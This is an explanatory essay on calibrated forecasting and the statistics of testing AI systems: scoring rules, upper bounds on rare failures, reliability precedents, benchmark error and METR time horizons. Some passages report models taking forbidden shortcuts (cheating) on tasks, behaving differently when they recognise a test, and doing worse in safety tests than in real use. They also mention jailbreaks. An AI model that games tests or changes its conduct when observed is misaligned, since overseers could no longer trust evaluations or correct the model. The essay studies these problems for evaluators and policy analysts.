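# Calibrated and granular assessment of AI capabilities and effects that are hard to test

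## What calibrated and granular estimates are, and why AI is hard to test

A calibrated estimate is a probability from a source whose probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about 70% of the events the source gives a 70% probability occur. A granular estimate either uses a fine scale (63% instead of "likely") or splits a broad claim into several specific ones. Forecasters, AI evaluators and policy analysts use such estimates for questions about artificial intelligence that no direct experiment can answer, such as how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is.

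The claim "AI will help terrorists make weapons" is too broad to score, because almost any outcome would fit it, from a chatbot tidying up a pamphlet to a pandemic. Putting numbers on it requires saying who gets help, with what, how much and by when. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* specifies most of these. It considers AI that helps people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and draw up a workable plan of attack. It assumes that the share of these graduates who can make the pathogen rises by 10 percentage points. On those assumptions, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. A sceptic who thinks that graduates would gain the skill but seldom want to use it can then dispute that part of the estimate.

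Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, also asked about a fixed date. They surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions), on how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. This second estimate is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Comparing the two estimates shows how much the experts thought this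 one capability mattered.

Hopeful claims need the same treatment. "AI will transform medicine" leaves open which disease, which measure of health and which year.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The 0.3% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a forecaster expects the event given the available evidence. It can't be a frequency, because 2028 happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists model states of opinion as probabilities, and learning as the revision of those probabilities.

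A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, meaning how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack as 1 in 3.5 million, based on the record from 1970 to 2007. The figure depends on the years chosen. There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics, so the forecaster has to take a base rate from similar cases and adjust it.

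When the adjustment is mostly guesswork, an assessor can state an interval probability, which is a range instead of a single value. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who knows too little to say that a model has exactly a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information, and so says 25% to 50%. The paper compares this range to coin flips, with the error at least as likely as two heads in a row and at most as likely as heads on a single flip. More research could narrow the evaluator's range, but it wouldn't remove the randomness of an actual coin flip.

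A probability and the confidence behind it are separate things. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, point out that most people would, with high confidence, give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows nothing about a question may also answer 50%. Wilson and colleagues want assessors to state the strength of their knowledge (strong, moderate or weak) beside the number so that readers can tell these cases apart.

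Friedman and colleagues measure granularity of scale by the number of "bins" into which a way of stating probabilities divides the range from 0 to 1. Whole percentages make 101 bins, while a list of seven approved phrases makes seven. The extra bins carry information, since rounding forecasters' numbers makes them measurably less accurate. An estimate can have a granular scale without having granular parts. For example, a person can state a p(doom), the informal name for someone's probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity, to the nearest percentage point and still have made only one undivided claim.

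### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Mellers and colleagues use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave 60% to Assad's staying would score (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 if Assad stayed and (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 if not. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way. (Glenn Brier's original formula of 1950 adds up the squared errors for both outcomes and so doubles every score. Some papers still use it, which matters to anyone comparing numbers between them.)

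Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. Suppose a forecaster believes p but reports q. The score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. Any departure from the forecaster's best estimate therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

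Calibration alone is not enough for a good score. Take ten events, of which five happen. Ana says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Ben says 80% for five of the events, and four of those happen; he says 20% for the other five, and one of those happens. In each group Ben has four errors of 0.2 and one of 0.8, so his score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help someone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. Ana's forecasts lack resolution, which is the extent to which a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

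Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability, resolution and uncertainty are calculated from forecasts grouped by stated probability. For each group, p is the stated probability and q is the share of its events that happened. The share of all events that happened is y. Reliability is the average of (p − q)² across groups, weighted by their size. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average of (q − y)², weighted the same way. Uncertainty is y(1 − y), which depends only on the events.

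*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that the average squared error within a group is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the groups, (p − q)² is reliability, and q(1 − q) is uncertainty minus resolution.

A third forecaster, Cleo, sorts the events just as Ben does but says 100% and 0% where Ben says 80% and 20%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
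|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cleo (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Overconfidence worsens Cleo's score by 0.04, but she still scores better than Ana, who is perfectly calibrated. The uncertainty term is also the score of someone who states the overall frequency every time, so it serves as a benchmark. A forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

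The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities, a weakness that matters for forecasts of AI risk. If an event's true chance is 0.3%, a forecaster who says 1.5% has overstated it fivefold, but the error adds only (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144, to the expected penalty. An ordinary comparison of forecasters would not detect a difference that small.

### Single forecasts and unique events

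A single forecast is nearly impossible to judge, because any probability other than 0% or 100% is compatible with either outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, and another gives 1.5%. If no epidemic happens, that result favours the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.01, since the forecasters had given it probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast by a factor of five, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

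The forecast has to be checked in other ways. We can look at the forecaster's record on many other questions, or at the parts of the forecast that can be checked early, which is where granularity helps. Most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This showed that most participants were wrong about the timing, years before any forecast about 2028 could be checked. By the median expert's own conditional forecast, it also meant that the risk to plan for was now closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

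A unique event can have a probability if probability means degree of belief, which requires evidence but not repetition. An older objection holds that unique events have no probability, and it has some force if probability means long-run frequency. Friedman and colleagues trace this objection to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that probabilities "are of no real value" without large volumes of reliable data, and to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 of matters on which "We simply do not know." But the line between unique and repeatable events is less firm than the objection requires. Mellers and colleagues cite the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the class of comparable cases. For example, no two house fires are alike, but insurers price fire risk by deciding which differences to ignore.

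These replies show that such probabilities make sense, but whether they are accurate is an empirical question. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. The forecasts answered 344 questions about one-off events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3%, and by about 1% when they had training and worked in teams. If probabilities for one-off events were meaningless, we would not expect them to match the observed frequencies so closely.

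The tournament does not fully answer Keynes. Its forecasters worked on questions whose outcomes arrived soon enough to score, and some had been trained to use a probability scale. Nobody has had feedback on forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics. The tournament is therefore good evidence that people can give meaningful probabilities for unique events, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate as low as 0.3% about something so new.

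### Why AI is hard to test

Estimates like these matter more because no one can simply run the experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. If governments act early, they may entrench useless measures, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. Several separate obstacles slow the evidence down.

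Some failures are too rare for a test of practical size to detect reliably. If a fault appears once in a million requests, a trial of 10,000 requests has about a 99% chance of missing it. Yet Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them made one request, the fault would appear about 700 times.

Other tests are too dangerous to run, such as asking novices to grow a pandemic virus with a chatbot's help. In mid-2025, a group called Active Site ran a safer substitute, a randomised trial of how access to large language models changed people's skill at laboratory work. Estimating the real danger from such a trial still takes judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift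 (the improvement AI access brings over a person's other tools), a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. Developers have to make similar judgements. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

The effects also depend on people and institutions outside the model. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a test of what it can do would give the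 same result, even though the first risk is about three times the second.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. Under one legal standard for hiring, a selection process is unfair if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Wilson and colleagues observe that the 80% threshold comes from precedent and tradition, and that no empirical evidence shows that it identifies unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. An AI tool for screening job applications with a ratio of 75% would fail under the 80% threshold but pass under a 70% one.

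AI is also hard to test because new models arrive so quickly that findings can soon be out of date. In November 2026, a researcher writing as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, qualified a four-day-old finding that models often keep cheating at tasks even when it is obvious that they are in a test. Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

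It also illustrates the most awkward obstacle, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The ability to recognise tests seems widespread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, ranking a random pair correctly more than 70% of the time. How models respond to tests they recognise is much less clear. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap at OpenAI, where all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success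 rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard discount to test results, because even the direction of the correction varies.

Developers' disclosures do not yet show how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored 43% of audit transcripts as cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but gave little indication of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one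 model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

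## How much testing can prove about rare failures

A run of tests without a failure puts a ceiling on how often a system fails, and the ceiling comes down only as fast as the number of tests goes up. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the chances of the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

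(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

After three thousand clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials. Safety tests of language models are usually much smaller. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically turn up no failure, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. By the formula, it could still be as high as 0.15%.

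It isn't always clear what n is. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times each. Neither count can be used directly in the formula as the number of independent trials. A reported "0%" with no denominator gives no bound, and may be a small number rounded down.

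The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Large tests often rely on a second language model to judge the answers. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) found that such a judge, when asked only once, approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers. If a judge misses 94% of failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures provide only as much evidence as 180 trials in which every failure is noticed, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.7%.

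### The Bayesian version

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 0.1%, a run of this length with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the test, which Bayes' theorem then updates with the results.

A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

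∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. When m equals n, the answer is just over one half. Three thousand clean trials thus give only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean. The chance of getting through a first day of ten million uses without a failure is 3,001 in 10,003,001, or about 0.03%.

A uniform prior arguably assumes too much ignorance about a product built by a competent company. Under that prior, the expected failure rate before testing is 50%, and the probability that the system is perfect is zero. A better prior would need its own justification, and the argument would then depend on that justification rather than on the test.

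### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this limit decades before language models existed. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at this rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also show that an observer with no prior knowledge must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. Someone who wants a median of a million hours to the first failure, but will test for only a thousand, must be almost certain of that figure before testing starts.

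In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

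Testers also repair the faults they find, and reliability growth models use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the software will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

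Neither paper claims that such software is impossible to build. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people learned this from the record of many switches in use. A developer's reputation is a poor substitute for such a record. By the formula above with m = 1, a method that has succeeded on all ten previous projects still has a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of failing on the next.

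The standard calculation for driverless cars comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It calculates how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers, who have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. This is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles and 500 years.

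More common outcomes are much easier to test. To show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, the same fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. Researchers can therefore use the accident records of driverless cars to settle questions about injuries long before questions about deaths.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could in theory reach the aircraft standard. Language models partly fit this exception, since developers can run thousands of conversations at once. Testing them is less often limited by time than by a shortage of realistic trials and reliable judgements of the answers.

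### Ways round the limit

A test run without failures proves little on its own, so every way around this limit adds other information, such as evidence about how engineers designed the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

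With no deaths in testing, the worst case is simple. It puts 90% of the belief on the car just meeting its goal, with a death rate g, and 10% on the car being very slightly worse than human drivers, whose rate is h. (A much worse car would be easier to catch.) Each clean mile is a little likelier from the good car, and n clean miles multiply the odds in its favour by about e raised to the power n(h − g). The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence:

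n = ln(19/9) ÷ (h − g) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. But an assessor who is only 10% confident in the design needs 476 million miles, so the reduction is only as trustworthy as the 90% confidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem that can stop the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. A language model without such a subsystem offers much less basis for a strong prior. Even with a strong prior, no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim that the car is better than its design goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below that goal.

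A single failure can also undo the argument. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. If a good monitor might, as far as the assessor knows, practically never make one of these errors, then seeing that error once is such strong evidence against the monitor that worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no finite number of later successes restores it. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the same calculation gives a confidence that can recover with later successes, which is dangerously optimistic.

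Another approach gets more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may get a safe answer in the test and still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
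2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions.
3. Extend the line to the scale of real use. For example, growth between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of 1,000 test queries predicts the worst query in 100,000.

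Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of model and sample size, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than checking whether whole answers were useful. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method gives an estimate, while the 3/n formula gives only an upper limit. The largest extrapolation they tested was about a thousandfold, so extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data.

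Testers can also make the failure more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses unsafe versions of a model to produce harmful answers, then weights each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe model's. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* similarly reverses the change that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) made to a model's output scores, measures the failure where it is common, and uses the result to estimate the ordinary rate. Both methods give an estimate for a given prompt, and the tester must know which failure to look for. They can still miss failures that the altered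 model seldom produces.

Statistical certification requires less knowledge of the system, and Mouzouni's method needs only the ability to send it questions. The tester asks each question several times, ranks the answers by frequency, and uses a set of questions labelled with known answers to see how far down the ranking an acceptable one lies. The guarantee holds whatever errors the system makes, provided that the questions in use are interchangeable with the labelled ones. The "reliability level", an estimate of how often the most frequent answer is acceptable, ranged from 66.5% to 96.8% across the models and benchmarks tested. These figures are useful for choosing a system to sort customer enquiries, but the failure rates they imply are far too high to count as rare. Showing that failures are rare would still take many labelled questions, since even 500 without an error leave an error rate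 of about 0.6% possible.

### What breaks these methods

All these methods depend on trials that represent future use, but trials may not represent use by people who deliberately search for failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three attempts, while several prompts failed all three times, so an average failure rate describes neither group. An attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can reuse it and share it. An attacker can also keep retrying a prompt that rarely works, since a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, and they leave open how well their forecasts would hold against those who do.

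Conditions of use also change without any attacker. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more clean miles a car needs if its maker updates the software after the first 69 million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed, because the strong belief about the design applied only to the first version. Language models change every few months, and users keep finding new purposes for them. If a model can recognise a test, the test is also a different environment from ordinary use.

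Correlated failures also weaken the evidence, but less visibly. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the scenario alone decides the result, n is really 100 and the ceiling is 3%, not 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles a related problem by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. The assessor then needs defensible beliefs about that chance too.

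Correlation matters even more once a model is in use, because every copy has the same faults. The 10,000 daily failures in the first example might be scattered among millions of users, or they might all come within an hour of some event that the model handles badly. One copy also can't safely check another. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but two identical copies may fail together once in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which combining software versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply, even though separate teams had written them to the same specification, partly because some inputs are hard for any program.

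They advised against designs that need ultra-reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining reliability. About 30,000 representative trials without a failure can support a claim of that failure rate. The other mechanisms have to fail for different reasons than the software does, so a second copy of the same model would not be enough.

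## Capability tests and how to read their scores

When a model succeeds often enough for testers to count its successes, they can estimate its success rate directly instead of only setting an upper limit. Developers and outside evaluators usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The result is more useful as a measurement, with a margin of error and a set of test conditions, than as the mark out of 100 or the pass reported in headlines.

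### Sampling error and clustered questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For 70 right answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Many tests of hacking skill are smaller than this. Among those that the research organisation Epoch AI lists in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with known weaknesses. A model that succeeds on half of them has a margin of error of about 15 points on either side.

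Questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. The n questions are then worth only about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With 1,000 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 270, and the margin of error roughly doubles.

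Repeated runs of one task also form a group. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, r is about 0.67, and six runs of one task give only as much information as 1.4 runs on different tasks. Adding tasks would therefore improve the precision of the overall score far more than adding runs.

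A comparison of two models can be more precise than either score, because both models face the same questions. Suppose one gets 70 out of 100 and the other 76, so their separate confidence intervals overlap heavily. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus six more, they disagreed on only six questions, and equally able models would split those 6 to 0 in either direction only about 3% of the time. But if the second got 16 questions right that the first missed, and missed 10 that the first got right, chance could easily explain the gap. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart if developers publish only the totals.

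### Placing tasks and models on one scale

A percentage depends on how hard the questions are as well as how good the model is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the two. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty d on the same scale. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Evaluators estimate abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the observed results most likely. They can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models took both tests.

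Estimating difficulty from results matters because the labels that testers assign in advance may not fit AI systems. The security company Irregular sorts the challenges in its FrontierCyber test into four tiers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two OpenAI models:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
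| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the lower three tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either the tiers contain too few challenges for these results to mean much, or what is hard for people is not always hard for models. The breakdown by tier is still more useful than an average, which would hide that neither model solved anything in the top tier.

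The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Each model gets a single capability score, estimated from its results on whichever benchmarks it has taken. The index can therefore track progress over years, as benchmarks become too easy and harder ones replace them.

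ECI scores have no natural unit, since stretching or shifting the whole scale would leave every prediction the same, so analysts mostly report rates of change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study that used the index to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. It estimated that they have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also has its own variant of the index, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Mythos #3*, so two figures both called ECI may not be comparable.

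### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR's scale uses time as its unit, so readers can understand it without training in statistics. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It does not measure how long the model works; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

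METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, participants in the original study earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

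An AI agent then attempts the tasks, with software that lets it use tools. METR's staff check the runs for cheating and for signs that the agent had too small a budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Next they fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

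The last step is to read the horizons off the curve. The chance of success is 50% at t = h and 80% where (t/h)ᵇ equals one quarter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as two hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which puts b at about 0.8. The same curve predicts a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the answer. The 80% horizon is a starting point for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised, but that decision will often require a higher success rate.

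### The latest horizons and their error

In METR's original study of models released from 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

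The error on long horizons can be very large. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, that many of the estimates of how long those tasks take humans were guesses, and that the best models could solve nearly all of the suite. In May 2026, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

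The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for error in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend. One untested bias could change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

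The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI however long they take people. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Fithian's horizons did better than METR's on data left out of the fit, as measured by proper scoring rules (the family that includes the Brier score).

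Horizons also depend on which tasks are in the suite. METR (2026) introduced a new suite in January and judged the improvement worth a slight change in the quantity it was estimating. Nearly all the tasks concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

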